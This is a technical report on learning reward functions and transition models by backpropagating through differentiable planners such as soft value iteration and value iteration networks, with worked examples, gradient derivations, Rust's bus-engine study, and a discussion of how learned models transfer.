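# Learning transition models and reward functions by backpropagating through differentiable planners, and whether they transfer

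## Transition models, rewards and planners

A planner is a procedure that chooses actions by working out their consequences. It needs a transition model, which gives the probability of each next state after an action in a state, and a reward function, which scores how desirable a state or action is. A differentiable planner's output, usually a probability for each available action, changes smoothly as the transition model or reward function changes, which makes it possible to learn both from behaviour. A program measures the mismatch between the planner's actions and some observed or desired behaviour as a single number. It then computes the gradient of that number, meaning how fast it rises or falls with each parameter of the transition model and reward function, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the mismatch. Backpropagation, the method that computes gradients in neural networks, computes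 this gradient by working backwards through the steps of a plan.

Researchers backpropagate through differentiable planners to explain how another agent thinks and what it wants, and also to train planners that act well. In both cases, much of the value depends on transfer, or whether a transition model or reward function learned in one setting still works in another.

### A small grid

A three-by-three grid can illustrate most of the vocabulary. The centre square is a wall, the top-right square is the goal, and an agent starts at the bottom left. Each open square is a state, $s$. In every state the agent has four actions, $a$: up, down, left and right. An action moves the agent one square, or leaves it in place if the wall or the edge of the grid is in the way. This rule is the transition model, $P(s'|s,a)$. Its probabilities here are all 0 or 1, but on a slippery floor they might be 0.8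 for the intended square and 0.2 for staying in place. The reward function, $R(s,a)$, is 1 for the move that enters the goal and 0 for every other move, and the episode ends at the goal.

A discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards, so that a reward $t$ steps away counts $\gamma^t$ times as much as an immediate one. States, actions, transition model, reward and discount together form a Markov decision process, the standard framework in this field. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

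A policy, $\pi(a|s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of a state under a policy is the discounted reward that the agent can expect from there on, and the Q-value is the same quantity when the agent first takes a particular action and follows the policy afterwards:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s\right], \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,V^\pi(s').$$

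The start square is four moves from the goal, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ its value under the best policy is $0.9^3 = 0.729$. Going up or right from there has a Q-value of 0.729. Going left or down hits the edge and wastes a move, so its Q-value is 0.656.

A neural network can also map states directly to actions, without a transition model. *Amortized Low-Rank Adaptation for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reserves "policy" for such a network and "planner" for a system that evaluates candidate actions with a learned model. In this report, a planner's output also counts as a policy because it assigns probabilities to actions.

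### Ordinary and soft value iteration

Value iteration is the classic way to plan on such a grid. It starts with a value of zero everywhere and repeats one update:

$$Q_{n+1}(s,a) = R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}V_n(s')\,P(s'|s,a), \qquad V_{n+1}(s)=\max_a Q_{n+1}(s,a).$$

After the first pass, the two squares next to the goal have a value of 1. After the second, the squares two moves away have a value of 0.9. The fourth pass reaches the start square, and after that the values stop changing. The best policy takes the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

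This last step is poorly suited to gradient-based learning. Suppose the demonstrator, the agent whose behaviour a researcher observes, goes left where the planner goes up. Raising the reward for going left doesn't change the planner's choice until the two Q-values cross, and then the choice flips. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and can't be used to work out which way to adjust the reward. The planner also assigns probability zero to the demonstrator's action, which makes the likelihood of the whole demonstration zero and its logarithm undefined.

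Soft value iteration replaces the maximum with a smooth stand-in, the log-sum-exp, and the single best action with a graded preference:

$$V(s)=\alpha\log\sum_a \exp\!\big(Q(s,a)/\alpha\big), \qquad \pi(a|s)=\frac{\exp(Q(s,a)/\alpha)}{\sum_{a'}\exp(Q(s,a')/\alpha)}.$$

The temperature $\alpha$ sets how graded the preference is. Take two actions with Q-values of 1.0 and 0.9. At $\alpha=0.1$ the soft value is 1.031, and the policy picks the better action 73% of the time. At $\alpha=0.01$ it picks the better action more than 99.99% of the time, and the soft value is almost exactly 1. The slope of the soft value with respect to each Q-value equals the probability of that action, so every action receives a share of the gradient. Nikishin, Abachi and colleagues (2021), in *Control-Oriented Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Differentiation*, chose log-sum-exp over the maximum for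 exactly this reason. The smoothness also survives the repetition: as Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain, if the reward and the transition model vary smoothly with their parameters, then so do the converged values and the policy. (Softness inside the loop is not compulsory. The value iteration networks of Tamar, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Value Iteration Networks*, keep the hard maximum, which has a usable slope except at ties, and turn Q-values into action probabilities in a final layer.)

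Soft value iteration has the same convergence guarantee as ordinary value iteration. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that it converges to a unique solution and that each pass multiplies the largest remaining error by at most $\gamma$. At $\gamma=0.9$, 44 passes leave less than 1% of the initial error.

The temperature $\alpha$ still has to be chosen carefully, because log-sum-exp exceeds the true maximum by up to $\alpha\log|A|$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions. With four actions and $\alpha=1$, that is a bonus of up to 1.39 for each move, while reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. A soft planner with those settings would wander and almost never enter the goal.

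Graded choices have two standard explanations. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes an agent that earns a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices, which lets an analyst treat poor actions as random mistakes. Econometricians instead assume that the agent always takes its best action, but that its rewards include shocks that only the agent sees. Kang proves that the two models give identical Q-values and choice probabilities when their scales match, so no record of states and actions can show which one is correct.

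### From behaviour back to causes

Planning takes a reward and a transition model and returns behaviour. The inverse problem is to find a reward and a transition model that would have produced a given behaviour.

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to collect a reward that a designer has specified. In inverse reinforcement learning, the best-known problem of the inverse kind, the reward function is instead extracted from observed, optimal behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000) posed this problem in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, both to acquire skilled behaviour from an expert and to find out what a natural system is optimising. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) contrasts it with behaviour cloning, which copies actions directly, using the example of an expert who supplies routes across a city. Cloning reproduces the turn the expert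 took at each corner, whereas a recovered reward assigns weights to factors such as distance and traffic, which a planner can apply to streets where the expert never drove. Rawat and Rust report a large-scale application in which researchers fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes the transition model is known and infers only the reward. This is reasonable for route choice, since drivers and analysts agree on where the roads go. It is much less reasonable for someone operating an unfamiliar machine, who may not share the analyst's understanding of how it responds. Inferring the transition model as well makes an already ambiguous problem more ambiguous, because many combinations of reward and transition model can fit the same actions.

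### Three meanings of "transition model"

When the transition model is unknown, it matters whether that means the true dynamics or the believed dynamics. The true dynamics are how the environment responds to actions. The believed dynamics are the transition model that the demonstrator plans with, which may be wrong. Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, listed both as separate unknowns, alongside the demonstrator's reward. The demonstrator's choices provide evidence about the believed dynamics and the reward, while the states that follow those choices provide evidence about the true dynamics.

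In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) had 12 people play Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player fires a main engine and two side thrusters to land a craft between two flags. The players crashed often and seemed to play as if they underestimated gravity. The researchers assumed that the players wanted to land, and searched for a version of the game's physics under which the players' key presses would have been closer to optimal. The version they found ran more slowly than the real game, which also made the forces smaller.

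An analyst who ignored this difference and assumed the player knew the true dynamics would naturally but wrongly conclude from late braking that the player does not much mind crashing. Reddy and colleagues found the same kind of error in a simulated grid world. Standard inverse reinforcement learning failed to learn the right reward from a demonstrator with mistaken beliefs, but succeeded once it had an estimate of those beliefs.

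"Believed" is slightly inaccurate, because the believed dynamics are whatever transition model best accounts for the demonstrator's choices, which need not be the model the demonstrator would describe if asked. As the same researchers point out, a person may know the real physics and still plan with a simpler version because the full one takes too much computation. Slow reactions might look much the same in the data.

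The planning model is the transition model and reward that a trained planner uses internally, whether or not they match anything outside it. Suppose an engineer trains a planner to land the same craft and scores it only on safe landings. Training might settle on a gravity stronger than the real one, because plans made under strong gravity brake early and leave a margin for a sluggish engine. The landings would be good even though the gravity is wrong and no player believes in it. Nikishin and colleagues found something similar when they trained a transition model and reward purely for the returns they led to, in a problem with two states and two actions. The result had the same optimal Q-values as the original problem but looked quite unlike it, with deterministic transitions throughout. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues,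 2020) calls two models value equivalent if they produce the same value updates for all the policies and value functions under consideration, even if they differ in almost every other way.

### Explaining an agent, or training one

When the aim is to explain a demonstrator's behaviour, a method succeeds if it recovers the reward and the believed dynamics that produced that behaviour, including any mistaken beliefs. If a player underestimates gravity, a model with the correct gravity is a worse explanation. Nobody can observe a person's beliefs directly, so researchers have to judge the model indirectly, by how well it predicts choices it was not fitted to, especially when circumstances change. Economists particularly care about this kind of prediction. Rawat and Rust describe a study that estimated what Danish car buyers want from their behaviour under very high car taxes, and then computed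 what they would do under lower ones. Another study they cite estimated what professional tennis players believe about how the direction of a serve affects their chance of winning the game. This was possible because the reward was almost certainly 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it.

When the aim is a planner that acts well, success means the reward it collects under the true dynamics, or how often it reaches the goal on maps outside its training data. An inaccurate transition model is acceptable as long as the actions are good.

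The training data do not determine which aim a study has. Tamar and colleagues trained their grid-world planner to imitate demonstrations, but they wanted a planner that could navigate, not an account of the demonstrator's mind. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, combine elements of both aims. They estimate an expert's reward and believed dynamics together, with a setting for how accurate they presume those beliefs to be, and then test how well the resulting policy performs on simulated robots. Good performance there supports the policy but is much weaker evidence about the expert's beliefs because, as they note, a truly high reward and falsely optimistic dynamics are hard to tell apart.

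A transition model that explains a person's actions well can still be a bad model for choosing actions. A planner that used the Lunar Lander players' believed dynamics would crash as they did. To help the players, Reddy and colleagues used two transition models. Their system used the believed dynamics to infer where the player was trying to go next, then picked the action that would get there under the true dynamics. Players with this help landed significantly more often.

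### Kinds of transfer

The mildest change to the grid is a new map, where the walls are in different places but the agent can see them and the rule for moving stays the same. A table of transitions and rewards for each square of the old map is useless on the new one. A function that takes a picture of any map and returns its rewards and transitions can carry over, and Tamar and colleagues built their planner around such functions.

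When the goal changes, the transition model should still hold and only the reward needs replacing. This also applies to believed dynamics. Reddy and colleagues learned believed dynamics from tasks with known goals, then used them to infer a player's goal when it was unknown.

Transfer is harder when the dynamics change, such as when the floor becomes slippery or a walking robot's motors lose strength, because the same actions now have different effects. (Formally, a new map also changes $P(s'|s,a)$, but that change appears in the planner's input.) Ideally, we could keep the reward and replace only the transition model. Herman and colleagues describe the basic idea of inverse reinforcement learning in this way, with the reward as the most succinct statement of an expert's objective and easy to transfer to new environments. But this approach can fail, because Rawat and Rust show that two rewards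 that fit a demonstrator equally well under one transition model can predict different behaviour under another.

Finally, the agent may be different. A robot might use a reward learned from a person, or a researcher might use a model of one player to predict another. Preferences could plausibly transfer, at least between people who want the same thing. Beliefs about the dynamics are less likely to, because they can differ even when the goal is the same. An experienced Lunar Lander player and a beginner both want to land between the flags, but the beginner's sense of gravity would poorly predict when the experienced player will brake.

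## How the gradient reaches the transition model and the reward

The usual imitation loss measures how badly a planner predicts a demonstrator's actions. It is the negative log-likelihood, which is minus the sum of the log probabilities that the planner gives to the observed actions. The symbol $\theta$ denotes all the parameters of the reward function and the believed dynamics, and $\theta_i$ denotes one of them.

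### From an action's probability to its causes

With the temperature $\alpha$ set to 1, the soft policy is $\pi(a|s)=\exp(Q(s,a)-V(s))$, so the logarithm of an action's probability is $Q(s,a)-V(s)$. The slope of $V(s)$ with respect to each Q-value is the probability of that action, which gives

$$\frac{\partial \log\pi(a|s)}{\partial\theta_i}=\frac{\partial Q(s,a)}{\partial\theta_i}-\sum_{a'}\pi(a'|s)\,\frac{\partial Q(s,a')}{\partial\theta_i}.$$

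An observed action becomes more probable when a change raises its Q-value by more than it raises the average Q-value in that state. A change that raises every action's Q-value equally doesn't change the action probabilities.

The next step is to find how Q itself responds. Once soft value iteration has converged, each Q-value is the immediate reward $R(s,a)$ plus the discounted average value of the next state, $\gamma\sum_{s'}V(s')\,P(s'|s,a)$. Both $P$ and $V$ can depend on $\theta_i$. Applying the product rule, Herman and colleagues obtained a recursion:

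$$\frac{\partial Q(s,a)}{\partial\theta_i}=\frac{\partial R(s,a)}{\partial\theta_i}+\gamma\sum_{s'}\frac{\partial P(s'|s,a)}{\partial\theta_i}V(s')+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\sum_{a'}\pi(a'|s')\frac{\partial Q(s',a')}{\partial\theta_i}.$$

The reward derivative covers the effect on the immediate reward. The transition derivative, weighted by the value of each next state, covers the effect on where the action leads. The last term is the expected derivative at the next state, discounted by one step, which accounts for all later effects.

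This has the same form as the equation for the Q-value of a policy, with the first two terms in place of the reward. So the derivative of Q is the expected discounted sum of those two terms under the planner's own model and policy. Suppose $\theta_i$ is the reward for crossing one square. Then $\partial Q(s,a)/\partial\theta_i$ is the expected discounted number of crossings of that square after taking action $a$ in state $s$, under the same model and policy. If the demonstrator tends to choose actions that lead there more often than the planner's own choices do, the gradient update raises that square's reward.

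In this recursion, $P$ is the demonstrator's believed dynamics. The true dynamics don't appear in it, so their gradient comes only from the observed next states. If an analyst assumes that the demonstrator knows the true dynamics, as Herman and colleagues did in their experiments, a single transition model receives gradients from both the recursion and the observed next states.

### Why there is only one answer

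The recursion defines the derivative in terms of itself, so we need to show that it has exactly one solution. Once the plan has converged, the first two terms are fixed, and the last term is $\gamma$ times an average of the derivatives at later states. If two guesses at the derivatives differ by at most $d$ anywhere, they therefore differ by at most $\gamma d$ after one pass through the recursion. Because $\gamma < 1$, repeated passes from any starting guess converge to the same solution, and the error shrinks at the same rate as in soft value iteration.

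The recursion is also linear in the unknown derivatives. Let $g$ be the list of derivatives for all state-action pairs, $b$ the list of local effects from the first two terms, and $M$ the matrix whose entries are $P(s'|s,a)\,\pi(a'|s')$. Then

$$g=b+\gamma Mg,\qquad\text{so}\qquad g=(I-\gamma M)^{-1}b=b+\gamma Mb+\gamma^2M^2b+\cdots$$

Each row of $M$ holds probabilities that sum to 1, so the powers of $\gamma M$ die away and the inverse always exists. A program can solve the system directly or repeat the recursion until it settles. By Herman and colleagues' count, a direct solution takes a number of operations proportional to $(|S||A|)^3$ for each parameter, where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, while one pass of the recursion takes $(|S||A|)^2$. A 49-by-49 map with four actions has 9,604 state-action pairs, so that is roughly 886 billion operations against 92 million.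 At $\gamma=0.9$, the 44 passes that reduce the error below 1% would add up to about 4 billion. (These counts treat every state as reachable from every other. On a grid, where a move has only a few possible outcomes, a pass is much cheaper.)

### What reaches a transition probability

The probabilities of an action's possible outcomes must sum to 1, so raising one means lowering others. Moving a small amount of probability $\varepsilon$ from successor state $x$ to successor state $y$ directly changes $Q(s,a)$ by $\gamma\varepsilon\,[V(y)-V(x)]$. To keep the probabilities valid during training, programs usually compute them from unrestricted scores, with the same exponential formula that turns Q-values into a policy. The direct effect on Q of raising the score for successor $s'$ is then

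$$\gamma\,P(s'|s,a)\,\big[V(s')-\bar V(s,a)\big],$$

where $\bar V(s,a)$ is the average value of the successors under the current model. When the demonstrator takes an action more often than the planner predicted, the gradient shifts that action's outcomes towards states of above-average value. In effect, it explains an unexpected choice by making the demonstrator more optimistic about that choice. The factor $P(s'|s,a)$ also means that an outcome which the model considers almost impossible receives almost no gradient, however valuable it is.

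If two successors have equal value, the direct signal does not distinguish them. On the three-by-three grid, the square above the start and the square to its right are both three moves from the goal and, by symmetry, have the same value. The demonstrator's choices at the start therefore can't show whether the demonstrator believed "up" leads up or right. A record of where the agent landed would show what "up" does, but not what the demonstrator believed. If squares share parameters, so that one rule governs "up" everywhere, then squares where going up and going right differ in value can supply the missing gradient.

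This matters at the start of training if a program sets every reward to zero in a problem with no terminal state. All states then have the same value, and the transition model receives no gradient from the actions until the rewards change. The gradient can also vanish at the end of training. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, point out that a reward equal to the logarithm of the demonstrator's action probabilities reproduces the behaviour exactly, with a soft value of zero in every state. By the formula above, the transition parameters then receive no gradient, and every transition model fits equally well.

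Transition models that differ only in how they divide probability among next states of equal value can plan equally well, which is the idea behind value equivalence. This is a problem for someone trying to recover an agent's beliefs, because the gradient gives no signal to distinguish between such models.

### A fit that matches behaviour and gets both parameters wrong

Even where the successors differ in value, the gradient may divide a correction badly between the transition model and the reward. For example, suppose a safe action gives a reward of 1, and a risky action gives a reward of $r$ with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. The Q-values are 1 and $pr$, so the soft policy picks the risky action with probability $\sigma(pr-1)$, where $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ is the sigmoid. The demonstrator believes that $p=0.5$ and has $r=4$, so it picks the risky action 73.1% of the time.

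Suppose the fit starts at $p=0.6$ and $r=3$, which predicts 69.0%. The average log-likelihood per choice rises with $pr$ at a rate equal to the gap between the observed and predicted frequencies, which is $0.731-0.690=0.041$. The chain rule then gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial p}=0.041\times r\approx0.123,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial r}=0.041\times p\approx0.025.$$

The factor $r$ in the gradient for $p$ is the value gap between the two outcomes of the risky action, $r-0$, as in the general formula. A step of size 0.5 moves the parameters to $p=0.662$ and $r=3.012$. The planner now predicts 73.0%, and almost no gradient remains. The true values were $p=0.5$ and $r=4$, so the step moved $p$ in the wrong direction and hardly changed $r$.

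More demonstrations of the same choice would not help, because any pair with $pr=2$ fits perfectly. The starting point determines which of these pairs training reaches. With very small steps, $p^2-r^2$ stays constant, so a fit that starts at $(0.6,\,3)$ ends near $(0.664,\,3.013)$, while one that starts at $(0.3,\,5)$ ends near $(0.399,\,5.007)$. Measuring the payment in cents instead of dollars would also change where training stops, because it would change the relative sizes of the two gradients while leaving the model the same.

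The error becomes visible if, for example, the prize rises to a known 6. The demonstrator would then take the risk 88% of the time, but the fitted belief of 0.662 predicts 95%. A record of how often the risky action won the prize could correct $p$, provided the demonstrator's belief was accurate.

### Unrolling and implicit differentiation

A program can compute the gradient by unrolling the planner. It treats the $K$ passes of soft value iteration as $K$ layers of a neural network, stores the result of every pass, and backpropagates from the last to the first. Implicit differentiation uses only the finished plan. Let $f$ stand for one pass, so that the finished values satisfy $V=f(V,\theta)$. Differentiating both sides and rearranging gives

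$$\frac{dV}{d\theta}=\left(I-\frac{\partial f}{\partial V}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta}.$$

This is the linear system of Herman and colleagues, written for $V$ instead of $Q$. Bacon, Schäfer and colleagues (2019) explain in *A Lagrangian Method for Inverse Problems in Reinforcement Learning* that the unrolled derivative approaches this one as the number of passes grows, but equals it only in the limit.

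The clearest difference is in memory, because unrolling has to store all $K$ intermediate results and implicit differentiation stores only the last. Zhao, Xu and Wong (2022), in *Scaling up and Stabilizing Differentiable Planning with Implicit Differentiation*, tested both on mazes, using graphics cards with 11 GB of memory. Their largest unrolled planner, which replaces the value update with a gated neural network, ran out of memory at 80 passes on 27-by-27 mazes. On 49-by-49 mazes, they could not train it even with 30 passes, but the implicit version solved nearly all of the mazes with 80 passes.

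Computing time differs less than one might expect, because each backward step in either method takes about as long as a forward pass. Unrolling needs as many backward steps as there were forward passes. Implicit differentiation needs enough steps to solve its own equation, and Zhao and colleagues found that about 15 were sufficient at every map size they tried. Large planners use repeated passes rather than solving the system directly, because the computation for a direct solution grows roughly as $n^3$ for $n$ unknowns, according to *One-step differentiation of iterative algorithms* (2023). A program can also start these passes from the previous training step's solution. This is called a warm start, and it may speed up convergence, according to *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024).

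Comparing errors is harder, because the two methods approximate different things when planning stops early. Consider a planning problem with one state and one action, where the reward is $\theta$ at every step and $\gamma=0.9$. The true value is $10\theta$, so the correct derivative is 10. Ten passes from zero give a value of $6.51\theta$ and an unrolled derivative of 6.51. This derivative is exact if the planner always stops after ten passes, but 35% too low if it continues to convergence. Implicit differentiation gives 10 even though the value is still wrong. It doesn't have this advantage for a transition parameter, because that derivative depends on the unconverged values. On the three-by-three grid, planning with fewer than four passes gives equal values to all the squares within one move of the start, so neither method gives a direct gradient for the transition probabilities from the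 start.

*On the Iteration Complexity of Hypergradient Computation* (Grazzi, Franceschi and colleagues, 2020) proves bounds on the gradient error of unrolling and implicit differentiation after $K$ steps, for updates that shrink all differences by a factor $q<1$. Both bounds fall roughly as $q^K$, but one term in the unrolling bound has an extra factor of $K/q$, while the corresponding factor for implicit differentiation never exceeds $1/(1-q)$. At $q=0.9$ and $K=44$, those factors are about 49 and 10. The bounds are only upper limits on the error, but unrolling also gave the least accurate gradients on average in the paper's experiments on simpler problems.

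That advantage depends on the update being a contraction. When Grazzi and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits without enforcing this condition, implicit differentiation became unstable at all but a few learning rates, and unrolling suffered less. Soft value iteration with valid probabilities and $\gamma<1$ always meets the condition, but many learned planners replace the probabilities with unconstrained weights, so they may not meet it. Zhao and colleagues' mixed results are consistent with this. In planning for a two-jointed robot arm on an 18-by-18 map, the gated planner succeeded on 97% of test tasks with implicit differentiation and 80% with unrolling. The original value iteration network did better with unrolling, at 90% against 81%. With only about 10 forward passes, the implicit planners lost more accuracy than the unrolled ones, and Zhao and colleagues recommend unrolling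 when passes are few.

Differentiating only the final pass takes less computation. For soft value iteration, though, this would discard the last term of the recursion, so a reward at the goal would send no gradient to a choice made three moves earlier. The approach suits Newton's method better, which converges so quickly that its last step hardly depends on the earlier ones.

### One training loop

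The recursion computes separate derivatives for every parameter, which is wasteful when a neural network supplies the reward or the transition model. Since training requires only the gradient of one number, the program can instead solve the linear system in the opposite direction, once for all parameters. In the loop below, $n(s,a)$ is the number of times the demonstrator took action $a$ in state $s$, and $n(s)$ is the number of visits to $s$.

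```
choose starting parameters θ_R (reward) and θ_P (believed dynamics)
V ← 0 for every state

repeat until the log-likelihood stops rising:

    R ← reward function with parameters θ_R
    P ← transition model with parameters θ_P

    # plan: soft value iteration
    repeat until V stops changing:
        Q(s,a) ← R(s,a) + γ · Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) · V(s')
        V(s)   ← log Σ_a exp Q(s,a)
    π(a|s) ← exp(Q(s,a) − V(s))

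    # compare: observed count minus predicted count
    e(s,a) ← n(s,a) − n(s) · π(a|s)

    # send the mismatch through the plan
    w ← e
    repeat until w stops changing:
        w(s,a) ← e(s,a) + γ · π(a|s) · Σ_x,b P(s|x,b) · w(x,b)

    # adjust both models, with step size η
    G_R ← Σ_s,a w(s,a) · ∂R(s,a)/∂θ_R
    G_P ← γ · Σ_s,a w(s,a) · Σ_s' V(s') · ∂P(s'|s,a)/∂θ_P
    θ_R ← θ_R + η · G_R
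    θ_P ← θ_P + η · G_P
```

The mismatch $e$ is positive for actions that the demonstrator took more often than predicted and negative for the others. The inner loop for $w$ carries $e$ forward along the believed transitions, so $w(s,a)$ is the discounted number of additional times the demonstrator's choices would lead to that state and action, compared with the predicted choices. The update raises the reward where $w(s,a)$ is positive. An implementation that unrolls the planner would instead store every pass of the planning loop and use automatic differentiation in place of the loop for $w$.

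Herman and colleagues' algorithm computes the same gradient in the forward direction, one parameter at a time. It starts with a rough transition model estimated from the observed next states, which is sensible because the starting point can matter a lot.

### Rust's bus engines

Economists were fitting models of decision-makers in this way in the 1980s. In *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, Rust (1987) studied Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month, Zurcher could keep a bus's engine, at an operating cost that rose with its mileage, or pay to replace it and reset the mileage to zero. Rust had ten years of monthly records for 104 buses and wanted to infer the costs that would make Zurcher's decisions optimal. In a footnote he called this the "inverse" of the usual problem in operations research, more than a decade before Ng and Russell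 posed the problem for machine learning.

If Zurcher had been strictly optimal, he would have replaced every engine at the same mileage, but the actual replacements came at anywhere from about 82,000 to 387,000 miles. Rust therefore assumed that Zurcher also saw things missing from the records, such as a driver's report or a free service bay. With a convenient distribution for these unrecorded factors, the model becomes soft value iteration, including the log-sum-exp.

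Rust called the fitting procedure the nested fixed point algorithm. An inner loop solves the planning problem for the current parameters, and an outer loop changes the parameters to raise the likelihood. The inner loop used a form of Newton's method, which solves a linear system with the same matrix as implicit differentiation, so the derivatives of the plan took little extra computation. With mileage divided into 90 intervals, an IBM PC took about a minute to solve the planning problem and four minutes for each full evaluation of the likelihood and its derivatives. According to Rust's software page, *Nested Fixed Point Maximum Likelihood Algorithm*, a 1988 companion paper set out the general statistical theory, and the bus study won the 1992 Frisch Medal.

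Rust estimated the transition model mostly outside the planner. He first estimated the monthly mileage probabilities from odometer readings, which required no planning, then estimated the costs from Zurcher's decisions, and finally refined all the estimates together. The last step hardly changed them. In the one-step example, this corresponds to fixing $p$ from observed outcomes and then inferring $r$ from the choices. This approach assumes that Zurcher's expectations about mileage were correct.

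Other parameters could still trade off against each other. Rust fitted one model in which Zurcher valued the future almost as much as the present, and another in which he ignored the future. In the second, operating costs had to rise about 27 times as steeply with mileage to explain the same decisions. The two models fitted almost equally well, with log-likelihoods of −6,055 and −6,062 over 8,156 bus-months, though Rust's test favoured the first.

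Later methods try to avoid solving the whole planning problem for every new set of parameters. The main obstacle, as Kang describes it, is that dividing each of $d$ state variables into a grid makes the number of states grow exponentially with $d$. In 1993 Hotz and Miller inferred the differences between Q-values in each state from observed choice frequencies, which removes the inner loop but still requires a transition model. In 2012 Su and Judd treated the values as additional unknowns and imposed the planning equation as a constraint. Bacon and colleagues had a similar aim, and their method improves the fit and reduces violations of the planning equation at the same time. When they used it to imitate a controller balancing a pole on a cart, the imitation loss stayed flat until the equation roughly held, then fell quickly. Kang also presents a newer gradient-based estimator that combines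 a loss for mispredicted choices with one for violations of the soft planning equation.

Current statistical work focuses more on how far to trust the answer than on speed. Rust had to choose a formula for operating costs in advance, and a wrong formula could bias everything computed from it. Van der Laan and colleagues allow flexible machine-learning estimates of both behaviour and transitions, then correct for the errors these introduce. This gives valid confidence intervals for quantities such as the reward a decision-maker would collect under a different policy, or after losing some of the available actions. Their method takes the discount factor as known and, like Rust's, learns the transition model from recorded outcomes. If a maintenance chief misjudged how quickly mileage builds up, either analysis would therefore assume the chief's expectations were accurate and estimate different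 costs instead.

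## Choosing a differentiable planner

Rust could plan exactly because dividing mileage into 90 intervals gave him only 90 states. Large maps and moving machines have too many states to plan exactly, so designers of differentiable planners exploit the problem's structure, such as moves that only reach neighbouring squares. Building in such an assumption makes planning faster, but the planner then can't learn a transition model that violates it.

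### Small discrete problems

If every state fits in a table, exact soft value iteration is the safest choice. Every transition probability and reward can be a free parameter, and the plan it converges to is unique and has well-defined gradients. A researcher can also read the learned numbers directly as probabilities and rewards, which helps when the goal is to explain a demonstrator's behavior.

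The main weakness of a full transition table is its size. A 49-by-49 map with four actions has 2,401 states, so the table would hold about 23 million probabilities, and each planning pass would use all of them. Demonstrations also provide little evidence about squares that neither the demonstrator nor the planner tends to visit, so many of the entries for those squares would stay near their starting values. Both problems become much smaller if each action follows the same rule everywhere on the map.

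### Grids

The value iteration network of Tamar and colleagues builds this shared rule into a neural network. It relies on convolution, an operation from image processing that slides a small grid of weights, called a kernel, over an image and computes a weighted sum at each position. On a grid where moves are local, averaging the values of the next states is exactly this kind of weighted sum. The network plans in five steps:

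1. A small convolutional network takes a picture of the map, including the obstacles and the goal, and outputs a reward for every square.
2. The planner convolves the reward map and the current value map with a set of 3-by-3 kernels. Each set produces one "channel", an image that holds the Q-values of one action at every square. This is the Bellman backup, the standard name for one update of value iteration.
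3. At each square, the planner takes the maximum over the action channels, which gives a new value map.
4. It repeats the second and third steps $K$ times with the same kernels.
5. It reads out the Q-values at the agent's current square, and a final layer turns them into action probabilities.

In symbols, with $(i,j)$ for a square and $u$ and $v$ running from −1 to 1, one pass is

$$Q_a^{(k)}(i,j)=\sum_{u,v}\Big[W^R_{a,u,v}\,R(i-u,j-v)+W^V_{a,u,v}\,V^{(k-1)}(i-u,j-v)\Big],\qquad V^{(k)}(i,j)=\max_a Q_a^{(k)}(i,j).$$

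The value kernel $W^V$ takes the place of the discounted transition model. For "up" with $\gamma=0.9$, it could have a weight of 0.9 for the square above and 0 elsewhere. If the move failed 20% of the time, the weights would be 0.72 for the square above and 0.18 for the current square. On a 49-by-49 map with four actions, applying these kernels takes about 86,000 multiplications per pass, compared with 23 million for the full transition table.

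Training unrolls the $K$ passes and adjusts the reward network, the kernels and the final layer together. Reusing the same kernels in every pass helps. On 16-by-16 maps with the full training set, Tamar and colleagues measured success rates of 99.3% with shared kernels and 95.6% with separate kernels for each pass. With a fifth of the data, the rates were 98.2% and 91.9%.

The kernels are only loosely a transition model, though. Their weights need not be positive or sum to $\gamma$, and the channels need not correspond to real actions. *Scaling Value Iteration Networks to 5000 Layers for Extreme Long-Term Planning* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) trained such planners with up to 150 channels for an agent with four moves. The kernels are also the same everywhere, so they can't represent a wall that blocks a move. Training compensates by giving walls very negative rewards.

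The planner's grid doesn't have to match the real state space. In one experiment, Tamar and colleagues steered a particle with mass and inertia between obstacles. The planner worked on a coarse 16-by-16 map and passed a 5-by-5 patch of values around the particle to a second network, which chose the forces. They had only 200 training layouts, so they initialized the kernels to ordinary grid moves instead of random weights.

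### Learning transitions and rewards from different evidence

*Reinforcement Learning via Recurrent Convolutional Neural Networks* (Shankar, Dwivedy and Guha, 2017) uses the same link between convolution and value iteration but keeps the transition model closer to its ordinary meaning. Each kernel corresponds to one real action, and penalties during training push its entries towards valid probabilities.

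Their robot receives noisy readings of its position, so it maintains an estimate $b(s)$ of the probability that it is in each state. (The field calls this estimate a "belief", but it concerns where the robot is, not how the world works.) After action $a$ and observation $z$, the new estimate is

$$b'(s')\;\propto\;O(z|s')\sum_s P(s'|s,a)\,b(s),$$

where $O(z|s')$ is the probability of the observation in state $s'$. The sum is a convolution with the kernel for the chosen action. The robot takes random actions, and training adjusts the kernels to reduce the squared error between the new estimate and the observed position.

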